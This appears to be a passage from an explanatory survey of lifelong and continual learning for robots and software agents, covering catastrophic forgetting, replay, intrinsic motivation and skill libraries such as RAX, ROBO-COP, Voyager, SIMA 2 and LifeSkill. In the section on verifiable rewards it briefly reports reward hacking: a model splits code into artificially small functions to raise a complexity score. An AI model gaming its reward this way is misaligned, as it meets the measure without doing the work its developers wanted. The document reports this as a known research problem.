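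Modules also don't guarantee retention if the tasks share other parts of the network. CPC adds modules only when all existing ones are in use, and it also replays a small archive of old demonstrations. On a sequence of 25 tasks in five groups, the student finished at 28.0% with extra modules but no replay, 57.2% with replay but no extra modules, and 69.4% with both. The teachers averaged 81.6%. In this test, replay was the main reason the student kept old skills, while the extra modules gave the network more room to learn new ones.

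### LEGION's growing store of task knowledge

Meng, Bing and colleagues (2025) present a different kind of growth in *Preserving and Combining Knowledge in Robotic Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Their system, LEGION, organises what it learns about tasks into groups, without a fixed limit on the number of groups. It does this with a Bayesian non-parametric model. In models of this type, a new example joins an existing group or starts another according to

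score of an existing group = number of examples in it × how well it fits the new example

score of a new group = α × how well a new group would fit

Suppose a group for opening doors contains 80 examples, but its fit to a new example of pressing a button is only 0.001. Its score is 80 × 0.001 = 0.08. If α is 1 and a new group's fit would be 0.5, the new group's score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the model will probably create one. Another example of opening a door would fit the old group well and join it. The store therefore grows mainly with the variety of tasks, not with repetition.

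LEGION's policy receives this task knowledge and an encoded written description of the task. It learns by reinforcement from a stream in which each task appears only once. The researchers report that the robot could later combine skills it had learned this way to carry out longer tasks in the real world.

The groups help the policy tell tasks apart, but the tasks still share the policy's weights, which new training can overwrite. LEGION therefore also replays old experience, as Kushawaha and colleagues note, so it still has to store an archive of it.

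### Do large pre-trained models forget less?

Large pre-trained models might forget less because they already represent objects and movements in a general way, so a new task may need only small changes to their weights. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models Are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. The LifelongVLA paper cites their work as evidence that plain replay works surprisingly well for such models.

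Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) go further in *Simple Recipe Works*, whose subtitle calls these models "natural continual learners with reinforcement learning". Their recipe trains the model on one task after another with on-policy reinforcement learning, which learns only from the current policy's attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. On-policy learning reinforces behaviour the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the original policy, whereas imitation can move the model much further away.

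Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence on the other side in *RoboCasa365*. They trained GR00T N1.5, a pre-trained vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, on simulated kitchen tasks in four phases. The first phase had 65 single-skill tasks, such as turning a knob or picking up an object. Each later phase had 20 tasks that chained more of those skills together. In every phase, the model imitated demonstrations of only the new tasks.

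| Success on | After phase 1 | After phase 2 | After phase 3 | After phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill tasks | 41.5% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Tasks with 2–3 steps | – | 24.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Tasks with 4–5 steps | – | – | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| Tasks with 6 or more steps | – | – | – | 4.3% |

By the end, the model's success rate on the single-skill tasks had fallen by three-quarters, mostly during phase 2, even though the longer tasks consist of the same basic skills. Practising a skill as part of a longer task evidently didn't preserve the model's ability to perform it on its own.

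Lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause. The same kind of model, trained on 300 tasks at once, reached 43.0% on 18 single-skill tasks. That set differs from the 65 tasks in phase 1, so the comparison is rough, but training on many tasks together clearly didn't cause a similar collapse.

The model was also good at using old knowledge for new tasks. In a separate experiment, a model with kitchen pre-training reached 35.9% with 50 demonstrations per task, while a model without it reached 34.3% with 150. A model can therefore benefit strongly from pre-training on new tasks and still severely forget old ones.

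The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Yuke Zhu, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin and NVIDIA, is an author of both *RoboCasa365* and the paper on resistance to forgetting. The important difference is whether training includes old data. A pre-trained model may need to replay only a little of it to keep its skills, but the LifelongVLA and RoboCasa365 experiments both show that the model can lose most of them without any replay.

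The case for on-policy learning has some independent support. Kim and colleagues tested the Simple Recipe method on their simulated assembly tasks, where it forgot only 6.1 points on the three-task sequences and 1.9 on the five-task sequences. But its final success rates were 59.4% and 73.0%, below the 68.7% and 75.7% that the base model reached without any reinforcement learning. Some of the low forgetting may mean that the method hadn't learned much. On-policy methods need many fresh attempts, and this test limited the number, so a longer test might show more learning and perhaps more forgetting.

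### When a repair damages another skill

Forgetting also matters when developers improve a robot's performance on tasks it can already do. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Collective Experience Learning) automates the repair of failures on such tasks. When the robot fails, a model that can interpret images looks for the cause in the recording. The system rebuilds the scene in simulation, varies it around the conditions that caused the failure, and trains the policy there, first on generated demonstrations and then with PPO. The robot then runs the new policy, and the remaining failures guide the next cycle. This is close to the approach Vedder recommends, except that failures determine which scenes the system rebuilds.

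The researchers followed two tasks on the real robot through two repair cycles:

| | Before repair | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a basket | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Put a cup on a coaster | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Average | 62.5% | 75% | 92.5% |

The first repair raised the average success rate by 12.5 points, but success with the cup fell by 10 points, a drop that the average alone would have hidden. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single targeted update may expose or introduce failures that the training didn't cover. If each test had 20 trials, as in their main experiments, the drop is only two attempts and could be due to chance. The rise to 90% is much less likely to be due to chance.

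F4R also uses replay, by training on the original demonstrations throughout. Without these demonstrations, average success on four tasks in familiar conditions was 85% instead of 93.75%. The researchers say that the old data prevents forgetting. It may do so for particular behaviours, but the policy started at 62.5%, so its average success rose even without the old data, though by less.

### From a handful of tasks to a working life

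No physical robot in these studies learned more than six tasks in sequence. Kushawaha and colleagues trained six skills on a real arm, each with its own frozen column, and the LifelongVLA and ACCRUE sequences have at most five tasks. By comparison, a robot that learned one new skill a week for ten years would learn about 500.

Losses too small to detect over five tasks could ruin a skill over 500. Suppose each new task removes 1% of whatever success rate an old skill still has. A skill that starts at 90% would be at about 86% after four more tasks, a difference that 20 trials can't reliably detect. After 500 more tasks it would be below 1%. Even a loss of 0.1% per task would bring it down to about 55%. In ACCRUE's five-task sequence, the first skill scored 20, 19, 18 and 19 out of 20 in successive retests, which fits a loss of 1% per task as well as no loss. Losses may not build up like this,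 particularly with replay, but the existing tests are too short to show whether they do.

The protective methods would also have to handle many more tasks. LifelongVLA stores up to 50 moments per task and 500 in total, just enough for the ten tasks in its simulated test. With 500 tasks, it could keep only one moment per task. ACCRUE draws half of the actor's training examples from old tasks, so with 500 old tasks, each would supply about 0.1% of the examples. A larger memory is feasible, but the robot would also need more training to revisit every skill often enough. Kim and colleagues leave longer task sequences with a fixed total memory to future work.

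Checking whether a robot has forgotten old skills also takes time. Testing 500 skills 20 times each takes 10,000 attempts. At one minute per attempt, that is almost a week of nonstop testing, so a robot that learned a new skill every week and retested all the old ones would have no time left to do its job.

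## Choosing what to practise and storing skills on robots

A robot that has no time to retest 500 skills every week also has to decide which ones to practise. In most of the systems described so far, engineers chose a task, such as espresso or laundry, and the robot practised it until they chose another. This works if someone knows in advance what the robot will need, but nobody can foresee the layout, objects and habits of every home. The robot also stops improving when no engineer is there to assign the next task. To keep learning by itself, it has to set its own goals and tell useful practice from wasted time.

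### Practising where the error falls fastest

An ordinary reward comes from a task, such as making a good espresso. Intrinsic motivation is a reward that the learner calculates from its own experience, for example from how new a situation is or how quickly its skill is improving. It leads the learner to acquire skills that have no immediate use but may help later.

One form of intrinsic motivation is learning progress, which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner applied to robots in 2007. The robot keeps a record of its errors at each activity and calculates

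learning progress = average error earlier − average error now

It then practises the activity with the highest value. In this invented example, the error is the share of attempts that miss the goal:

| Goal | Error earlier | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Push the block to a mark | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Put the block on a shelf | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
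| Lift a table that is bolted down | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The robot practises pushing. It ignores touching, which it has mastered, and lifting the table, which it can never do. If it practised whatever it failed at most, it would keep pulling at the table forever. When its error at pushing levels off, it is no longer making progress there, and the shelf becomes the best choice. The robot therefore moves from easier goals to harder ones without a person arranging them.

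Rewarding surprise, meaning errors in the robot's predictions, has a different weakness, which is that the robot can get stuck on things it cannot learn to predict. Suppose it can watch a moving block or a screen of random black and white dots. With experience, its prediction error for the block falls from 40% to 10%, but its error for the dots stays at 50% because there is no pattern to learn. A reward equal to the error is eventually 0.5 for the screen and 0.1 for the block, so the robot watches the screen. A reward for learning progress, the drop in error, would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the screen, so the robot would have no reason to keep watching it.

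However, measuring progress takes many attempts. If each average covers only 20 attempts, an activity with a constant error of 50% will typically appear to improve or worsen by about 16 points by chance, nearly as much as the real progress in pushing, so the robot will sometimes practise the wrong thing. The basic rule also ignores skills that are getting worse. Some versions use the size of the change in either direction, which sends the robot back to skills it has begun to forget.

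### DREAM and the REAL competition

Developmental robotics tries to build robots that acquire abilities in stages, as infants do. In *DREAM Architecture*, Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020) describe a European project with this aim. They wanted a robot that could learn a task when its designer knew neither the task nor the surroundings, and could carry knowledge from one learning session to the next.

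Their architecture has three loops. The fastest runs a known policy, and a slower one learns new policies. The slowest changes how the robot represents its situation and its possible actions, for example by replacing thousands of pixels with the position of a button. Learning is much easier with a good representation, but a designer who doesn't know the task can't supply one.

The first stage has to work with almost no knowledge. Doncieux and colleagues tested it on two robots, a Baxter and a PR2, in front of a toy workbench with movable cars. Each robot divided the scene into small regions and used a classifier to predict which would move if pushed. It then pushed one, compared the scene before and after, and trained the classifier on the result. After about 50 pushes, its map of movable regions began to make sense. People supplied the pushing motion and the program that detected changes.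 The researchers call the implementation a proof of concept, and it lacks the component that would choose which learning stage to run.

Results like these are hard to compare because, as *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) points out, it is difficult to measure how effective an intrinsic motivation is. The REAL competition (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) was an attempt to solve this problem. A simulated robot first explores without tasks, rewards or human guidance. The organisers then test it on tasks it has never seen. *REAL-2019* (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first edition had 75 subscribers and six finalists, and proved very hard.

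The organisers later built their own system, which Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) describe in *REAL-X* as the first to score above chance. This implies that none of the earlier entries had. A simulated arm with a gripper stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects (a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle). It explores for about 21 simulated hours, and nobody puts the objects back. It then gets 50 tasks, each with a picture of where the objects should be and 50 seconds to move them there. An object exactly in place scores 1, falling to 0.5 at 5 cm away and 0.25 at 10 cm.

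During exploration, REAL-X tries about 15,000 actions and stores each one with the situation before and after it. In the test, it searches for a sequence of stored actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. The current situation never exactly matches a stored one, so the program first treats only nearly identical situations as the same, then loosens this standard step by step until it finds a plan.

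An optional component adds intrinsic motivation. A small network predicts whether an action will change anything in the scene, and the robot prefers actions that should. With one object, the scores were:

| Control of the arm | Random actions | REAL-X | REAL-X with the change predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made pushing motion | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Direct control of the joints | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

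The robot had clearly learned something useful without being given a task. In the first row, half of the 50 goals were impossible because the pushing motion can't reach the shelf. If those scored close to zero, the rest averaged about 0.44, the score for a cube left 6 cm from its target. With direct control of its joints, the robot could push objects off the shelf but never learned to put one on it. With two objects, it scored 0.095 out of 2, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

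The intrinsic motivation raised the share of actions that hit the object from one in six to about half, as intended, but the final scores rose by only about 0.01, which could be chance. Most of the robot's skill came from its first 2,000 actions. Cartoni and colleagues conclude that exploration should look for the new actions the planner most needs, such as one that lifts an object to the shelf, instead of collecting more pushes. A reward for change doesn't favour those actions over more pushes. A reward for learning progress might, because the robot's pushing had stopped improving, but they didn't test it.

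### RAX and skills stored as code

A robot in the REAL competition has to discover that objects exist, whereas a language model already contains a great deal of human knowledge about objects and tools, and can write programs. In 2026, several groups therefore put a language-model agent in charge of the robot's practice. The agent writes or calls a skill, checks the result, and stores the skill if it worked. Voyager, an agent that plays a computer game, used a similar library of code in 2023.

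*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called RAX. The agent receives an instruction in words, sometimes with a few images of the goal, and a limited number of practice attempts. At first it decides on every movement separately. Once it succeeds, it turns its decisions into a Python program that finds the objects, plans the movements and checks each stage. If the program meets a situation it can't handle, it stops and hands control back to the agent.

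The policy here is a program, and the agent improves it by editing the code. No neural network's weights change, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense, but the cycle of trial, result and revision is similar. The finished program is also far faster than the agent. The first time a Franka robot arm opened an air fryer, put a banana inside and closed it, the agent spent 72 minutes deciding what to do, while the finished program needed 18 seconds.

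The Franka arm learned four other tasks:

- finding a cube hidden under one of four shuffled cups
- wiping up a stain with a wet towel
- inserting pegs into holes with 0.1 mm of clearance
- taking apart and rebuilding a tower of irregular blocks

RAX also did well in simulation, where its average success on eleven tasks with robotic hands rose from 32% after two practice attempts to 87% after eight and 97% after 32. But the agent started each task with an empty workspace, so these figures measure how well it learns one task, not whether old skills help with new ones.

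Huang and colleagues tested the stored skills on an RB-Y1, a wheeled robot with two arms. In separate sessions, it learned to move an office chair, stack cups, carry a bucket and move a box. They then told it, in a single instruction, to pull out the chair, stack the cups, put them and a banana in the bucket, carry the bucket to a cabinet, tuck the chair back in and move the box. The agent called the stored programs for most of this and wrote new code to connect them. The bucket and box skills needed changes to only about 25 of more than 1,200 lines. The chair skill needed more work, because the robot twice failed to grasp the chair before the agent changed the program to reach 4 cm deeper.

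This is real reuse, and the program files make it easy to see exactly what the robot kept. Huang and colleagues describe the gains in efficiency as substantial, but their main results don't include a robot that attempted the same task with an empty library, so the number of attempts the library saved is unknown.

Storing skills as code also avoids the forgetting that happens when new training changes a network's weights, since writing a program for cups doesn't alter the one for chairs. A program enters the library only after it has succeeded without supervision. But editing a shared program could break another task that relies on it, so a growing library would also need regular retesting.

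In these experiments, people chose the tasks, switched on the robot's ability to move and reset the scene between attempts. When the RB-Y1 overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket from a squat, the operator told the agent to make the robot stand up first, and the agent saved that as a rule. After the air fryer program succeeded, the agent asked the operator to move and turn the fryer so that it could test the program in new positions. The program worked without help in all but one of them, and that failure exposed two errors, which the agent fixed.

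### LIFE and experience between tasks

RAX learns when someone gives it a task. *Learning to Live* (AgiBot's Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) describes a system called LIFE that is meant to learn between tasks too, so that a robot's knowledge of a building is better on its hundredth day there than on its first.

LIFE examines about one camera frame per second with a small model called RoboBeats, which estimates the probability that a new event has occurred. Recording starts when this probability passes 0.5 and stops when it falls below 0.3, so small fluctuations don't keep switching it on and off. The system stores the selected images with notes on the time, people and objects. If existing tools can't answer a question, the agent writes a new tool, checks it and adds it to a shared collection. This tool might search old images for a detail missing from the notes.

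RoboBeats resembles novelty-based intrinsic motivation, but it selects what to remember rather than what to practise. The frames it kept were more useful for answering later questions than the same number stored at regular intervals. RoboBeats learned from labelled video what counts as an event, which gives it some protection against random changes such as flickering dots.

The only evidence from a real robot is a replay of 24 hours of video that one robot recorded. The system built a memory from the video and used it to answer everyday questions about people, objects and activities. A robot can't practise in a recording, because its actions don't affect what happens next. The replay therefore tests memory and can't show whether stored skills make the robot physically more capable.

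People still ask the questions and can set rules for what the system should watch for. In one of the team's illustrations, the robot notices that someone often takes a snack and offers to fetch one the next time they meet. The robot finds this goal by observation, but the person has to agree before it acts.

### When a new policy may be worse than the old one

A library of programs can work around a weak policy, but can't improve it. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system, ROBO-COP, that updates both the library and the policy. A language model called the orchestrator decides when to use scripted movements and when to call π0.5, the vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts only tasks that someone has assigned, and has no separate time for practice.

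ROBO-COP saves the successful parts of each attempt, even if the attempt as a whole failed. If the robot picks up a cup correctly and then drops it beside the bin, the system keeps the pickup as a demonstration. One model judges each part from the program's logs and another judges it from the video, and the system saves the part only if both accept it. In one case, the logs suggested a successful grasp, but the video showed that the gripper had closed on nothing.

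Training on these recordings doesn't always improve the policy, and the only way to find out is to try the new version on real tasks. Suppose the old policy succeeds 70% of the time and the new one 60%. If the developers adopt the new policy whenever it succeeds in at least 7 of 10 attempts, they will adopt it 38% of the time. To detect the difference in four tests out of five, they would need about 350 attempts with each policy, and the new one would fail about 35 more times than the old one during the test. A factory may accept such a test once, but a robot that updates itself every week would need one every week.

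ROBO-COP limits the cost in several ways. A language model first decides whether there is enough useful data to justify training. The system then tries the new policy on the skills it was meant to improve, and falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement if it fails. It adopts the new policy only if the target skills work and

success rate during the test ≥ recent success rate − a tolerance

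The success rates of skills added by earlier updates must also stay within a tolerance, which tests retention while the robot works. A language model judges the target skills separately because the fallback can complete a task after the new policy fails, which would make the new policy look better than it is.

The orchestrator's notes also become outdated when the policy changes. If they recommend scripted grasps because the old policy kept dropping things, the robot will never discover that the new policy is better. ROBO-COP therefore marks such advice as unverified after each update.

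The researchers compared three versions on ten simulated tasks, with 100 learning attempts and 50 test attempts per task:

| Version | Average success in the test |
|---|---|
| Policy never changes | 64.8% |
| Policy retrained every 30 attempts and always adopted | 65.8% |
| ROBO-COP | 73.8% |

ROBO-COP rejected 5 of its 12 new policies. Always adopting them brought almost no benefit, which supports testing them first. But not all of ROBO-COP's lead comes from better policies. It scored 5.5 points higher than the unchanged version even on the four tasks where it kept the original policy, compared with 11.3 points higher on the six where it adopted a new one. On the three tasks that π0.5 could already do by itself, ROBO-COP scored 80.0%, below the unchanged version's 89.3%, even though it had adopted new policies for two of them after testing.

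Zhang and colleagues tested ROBO-COP on a physical robot arm with three tasks that involved sorting objects into containers. Each task had 50 learning attempts and 20 test attempts. Average success was 50.0%, against 38.3% without policy updates. All of the gain came from one task, putting a pot's lid on a towel and its contents on a plate, where success rose from 7 to 14 out of 20. That is promising but could still be luck. On the second task, ROBO-COP rejected the new policy, and on the third it never trained one. When the researchers forced an update on the third task, the robot succeeded 4 times out of 20 instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

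People still assigned every task and reset the scene after each attempt. The system also can't learn a skill from nothing, because all its demonstrations come from movements that the policy or the scripts can already perform at least sometimes.

### How far the robots choose their own goals

People chose nearly all the goals in the 2026 experiments. RAX practised with a chair, cups, a bucket and a box, then received a long task built mainly from skills it had practised, with a few additions such as putting a banana in the bucket. The researchers had already decided which skills would be useful later, which is the hardest part of choosing what to practise. The agent chose how to carry out each task and, with the air fryer, how to vary it.

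ROBO-COP's controller has a little more choice, since it can select up to four skills to improve at a time, but only from the tasks people assigned. Its choices partly resemble those of the learning-progress rule, because it avoids training skills at which the robot rarely fails, and an impossible skill would produce no successful recordings to train on. However, it doesn't measure how fast each skill is improving.

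REAL-X explored without a list of tasks to choose from, but it didn't set its own goals. It collected actions, and the test later supplied the goals. The robots with the most freedom have therefore learned little more than how to push things, while those with useful skills worked on tasks that people had selected.

A language model could propose exercises for a robot, such as stacking the cups or opening each drawer. It would draw on what people have written about homes and tools, so the list of exercises would be much longer, but most of them would still come from people. For a household robot that is mostly an advantage, because its owner wants help with familiar chores. The suggestions are less useful for problems nobody has described, such as a drawer that sticks unless the robot lifts it slightly. Measuring learning progress could help there by showing which proposed exercises the robot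 is getting better at.

The REAL competition's format would be a good test of this combination. Developers could leave a robot like the RB-Y1 in an office for 21 hours with no instructions, then give it 50 tasks that were new to both the robot and the developers. A second robot, with the same language model and an empty library, would attempt the same tasks. If the first robot did clearly better, that would show it can choose useful practice for itself.

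## Software agents that learn from one task to the next

In 2023, Voyager, a software agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, passed a simpler version of that test. It practised tasks it had set itself and saved the programs that worked. Its developers then gave it four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, which it finished sooner with its saved programs than without them.

Voyager stored everything it learned as code. Other software agents write notes in plain language or update the weights of a neural network. These methods preserve different things and fail in different ways.

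### Text, code and weights

Suppose an agent files expense claims on a website that requires dates with the day first, so the site rejects 10/27. After a few failures, the agent could save a note that the day comes first. A program would add this note to the model's context (the text the model reads before it acts) whenever the agent returned to the site. The agent could also save a function that converts dates and call it on later claims. Or its developers could train the model on the successful attempts until it entered dates correctly without a reminder.

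| | What it keeps | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in memory | Facts, preferences and advice | Space in the context at every use | The agent finds the wrong note or misapplies the right one |
| Code in a library | Procedures that run the same way each time | Writing, testing and searching for programs | The website changes, or a faulty program enters the library |
| Weights | Habits and judgement that are hard to put into words | Many attempts and a training run | Training damages other skills, and the change is hard to read or undo |

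One failure and one correction are enough to write a note, and a person can read and delete it. But a large collection of notes is hard to search well. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Anthropic's model Claude often ends an answer with an irrelevant memory, such as by relating a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

An agent that saves what it learns as text and code also depends on a model that doesn't change. If the model can't write a working program for a task, a library of its earlier programs may not be enough. Training the model's weights can improve it, but risks the forgetting described earlier.

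### Voyager's library of programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built their agent around GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that they could query but not retrain. The agent repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. It sees the agent's possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures, and its instructions ask for variety without too much difficulty.
2. The system finds the five stored programs that best match the task, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can call them.
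3. The program runs in the game. If it fails, GPT-4 revises it using error messages and feedback, such as a message that the agent needs two more planks.
4. A second GPT-4 agent judges whether the task is complete. If so, the program enters the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It was also the only one to make a diamond tool, though it did so in just one of three runs. Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system:

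| Change | Effect on the items discovered |
|---|---|
| Choose tasks at random | 93% fewer |
| Don't check whether the task succeeded | 73% fewer |
| Don't keep a library | Progress levels off later in the run |
| Let the weaker GPT-3.5 write the programs | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many |

The order of tasks mattered so much because Minecraft's tools depend on each other. An agent can't mine diamonds before it has an iron pickaxe, for example, so a task may be too hard if it comes up too early. The library mattered little at first. Without it, the agent made its first stone tool after 9 rounds instead of 11, but its first iron tool took 29 rounds instead of 21, and it never made a diamond tool.

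The test in a new world measured transfer directly. The agent started with no possessions, and each number is the average over its successful runs, out of three:

| Task | Rounds with the library | Rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one run failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Bucket of lava | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library saved between 22% and 47% of the rounds compared with an empty library. The main results for RAX, the robot agent that stores skills as code, lacked this comparison. The library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which completed none of its 12 runs without it and 4 of 12 with it.

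Voyager accumulated skills without reinforcement learning, since its weights never changed. New programs didn't overwrite old ones, and old programs made new tasks easier. But GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft, and a programming interface gave it the state of the game and high-level commands, so it didn't have to interpret the screen or control individual movements. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up project, points out that Voyager's instructions for choosing tasks focus on collecting resources, from wood to diamond, so its choice of goals was also narrower than it looks.

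GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. As the judge, it also sometimes failed to recognise that the string in the agent's inventory came from a spider the agent had just killed.

### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

An ordinary program can check the results of some tasks, so they don't need a language model as judge. The program can compare a number with the correct answer, run tests on a piece of code, or verify every step of a formal proof. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses such checks to train a model's weights.

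The model attempts the same problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. A common version of this training then compares the attempts, as FetchMan does for simulated robots, and makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful ones. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that its developers don't know.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

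A proof checker is unusually strict. Other checks measure only part of what people want, and a model can learn to exploit the difference, which researchers call reward hacking. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives the example of a model whose reward includes a measure of code complexity. The model splits its code into artificially small functions, which improves its score without making the code easier to read.

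According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI laboratories are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skills. This training isn't necessarily cumulative. If the tasks are mixed together, it is multi-task learning, which doesn't test whether an agent retains what it learned from earlier tasks.

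### SIMA 2 and a model that sets and scores tasks

Commercial video games rarely let an outside program read their internal state, so many tasks in them are hard to check automatically. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, used language models to check such tasks. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Its developers trained a small version of Google's Gemini model mainly on recordings of people playing, then used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

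SIMA 2 was first tested in two games outside this training, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, whereas its predecessor completed tasks in only two.

SIMA 2 then practised in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed a task based on the current situation. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a recording of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The developers trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process. The task-setting model also received the agent's results, so it could set more practice on weak skills, such as using ASKA's crafting menu.

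The team first measured the improvement on a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them, but after several rounds of training it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. However, the Gemini model that supplied the rewards also produced these scores. If it mistakenly scored standing next to a shelter as sleeping in it, training would reinforce that behavior and the final test would count it as a success.

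A second test is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. After the agent had practiced on tasks from the task setter, people instructed it to work through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. People still chose the broad direction of practice by telling the task setter to focus on skills that advance the game.

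The SIMA Team also had SIMA 2 practice in photorealistic scenes created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. SIMA 2 trained only in urban scenes, but its scores rose on most tasks in natural landscapes too. This suggests that it learned more than the details of particular streets, though most of the tasks involved finding and reaching things.

Learning to play games reduced some of Gemini's original abilities. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the model it was built from on a coding test, 15.4% lower on mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The team describes the losses as modest, but losing almost a fifth of the science score is substantial. The losses occurred even though the developers mixed Gemini's original training data with the game recordings, a form of replay. The figures predate the practice in ASKA, so they don't show how that practice affected older skills.

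### LifeSkill, from written lessons to weights

*Learning While Acting* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) describes LifeSkill, a system that learns through both text and weight updates. It turns failed attempts into written lessons, then trains the agent to act on those lessons without reading them.

In one example, the agent counts a library's fiction books by year of publication and has to find the years with more than 5 but fewer than 10. It searches for counts between 5 and 9, which wrongly includes 5. A second model, the extractor, examines the failure and writes a lesson that "exceeds" and "fewer than" call for strict inequalities. With this lesson in its context, the agent correctly searches for counts above 5 and below 10.

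A lesson can sound sensible without being useful, so LifeSkill tests each one. After a failure, the extractor writes several candidate lessons and the agent retries the task several times with each:

usefulness of a lesson = successful attempts with it / all attempts with it

The training program converts these scores into advantages with the formula that FetchMan uses for attempts.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts with each of four lessons, and succeeds three times with the first lesson, once with the second and never with the others. The usefulness scores are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the extractor more likely to write lessons like the first. The training uses DAPO, which limits the size of each change in much the same way as PPO.

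The agent's own training uses the attempts it made with the lessons. The system deletes the lesson from the input but leaves the agent's actions unchanged, then minimises

−average of [reward × log π(actions | task alone)]

The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the agent imitates only its successes. If this works, the agent will handle strict inequalities correctly in later tasks without a reminder. Both models keep learning this way as they work through a stream of tasks.

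Mao and colleagues tested LifeSkill on LifelongAgentBench, which has tasks in databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). All the methods in this table used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta:

| Method | Databases | Operating system | Knowledge graph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 16% | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Four past experiences in the context (best of several methods) | 63% | 49% | 36% | 49% |
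| Imitating successful attempts | 70% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DAPO) | 64% | 53% | 28% | 48% |
| LifeSkill | 82% | 64% | 32% | 59% |

LifeSkill had the best average, but it did worse than two of the simpler methods on the knowledge graph. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because attempts there are longer, so a single reward at the end provides less information about what went wrong.

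Testing the lessons clearly helped on database tasks. When a language model judged the lessons by reading them instead, accuracy on those tasks fell from 82% to 70%. On operating-system tasks, accuracy fell only from 64% to 62%.

The evidence that the agent absorbed the lessons is weaker. When the step that trains it to act without the written lessons was removed, it still reached 79% on database tasks and 60% on operating system tasks. No other step changes the agent's weights, and it solved 16% of the database tasks unaided, so it apparently reached 79% by retrying with the lessons. The main scores therefore seem to include tasks that the agent solved only after failing and receiving advice.

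The best results also required 16 retries of every failed task, four with each of four lessons. With one lesson and one attempt, accuracy on database tasks was only 25%.

Retesting on earlier tasks at the end of the stream gives a better measure of what the agent retained. LifeSkill scored 70.8% on database tasks and 55.2% on operating system tasks, compared with 60.4% and 46.9% for DAPO. LifeSkill had forgotten more (10.4 and 8.3 points, against 4.2 on both for DAPO) but still scored higher because it had learned more.

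The benefit also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, solved 74% of the database tasks without learning, and LifeSkill raised this to 83%. Much of the 66-point gain with Llama therefore came from teaching it things another small model could already do. Qwen's gains were larger on the operating-system tasks (15 points) and the knowledge-graph tasks (16 points).

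### Do deployed models learn from their own use?

LifeSkill changes its weights while it works, but the most capable general models apparently don't. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chat model it did a good job has no effect on its weights, which developers adjust in large steps before release. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports that the researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticized AI models in March 2026 because they stop learning at deployment and experts have to retrain them when conditions change.

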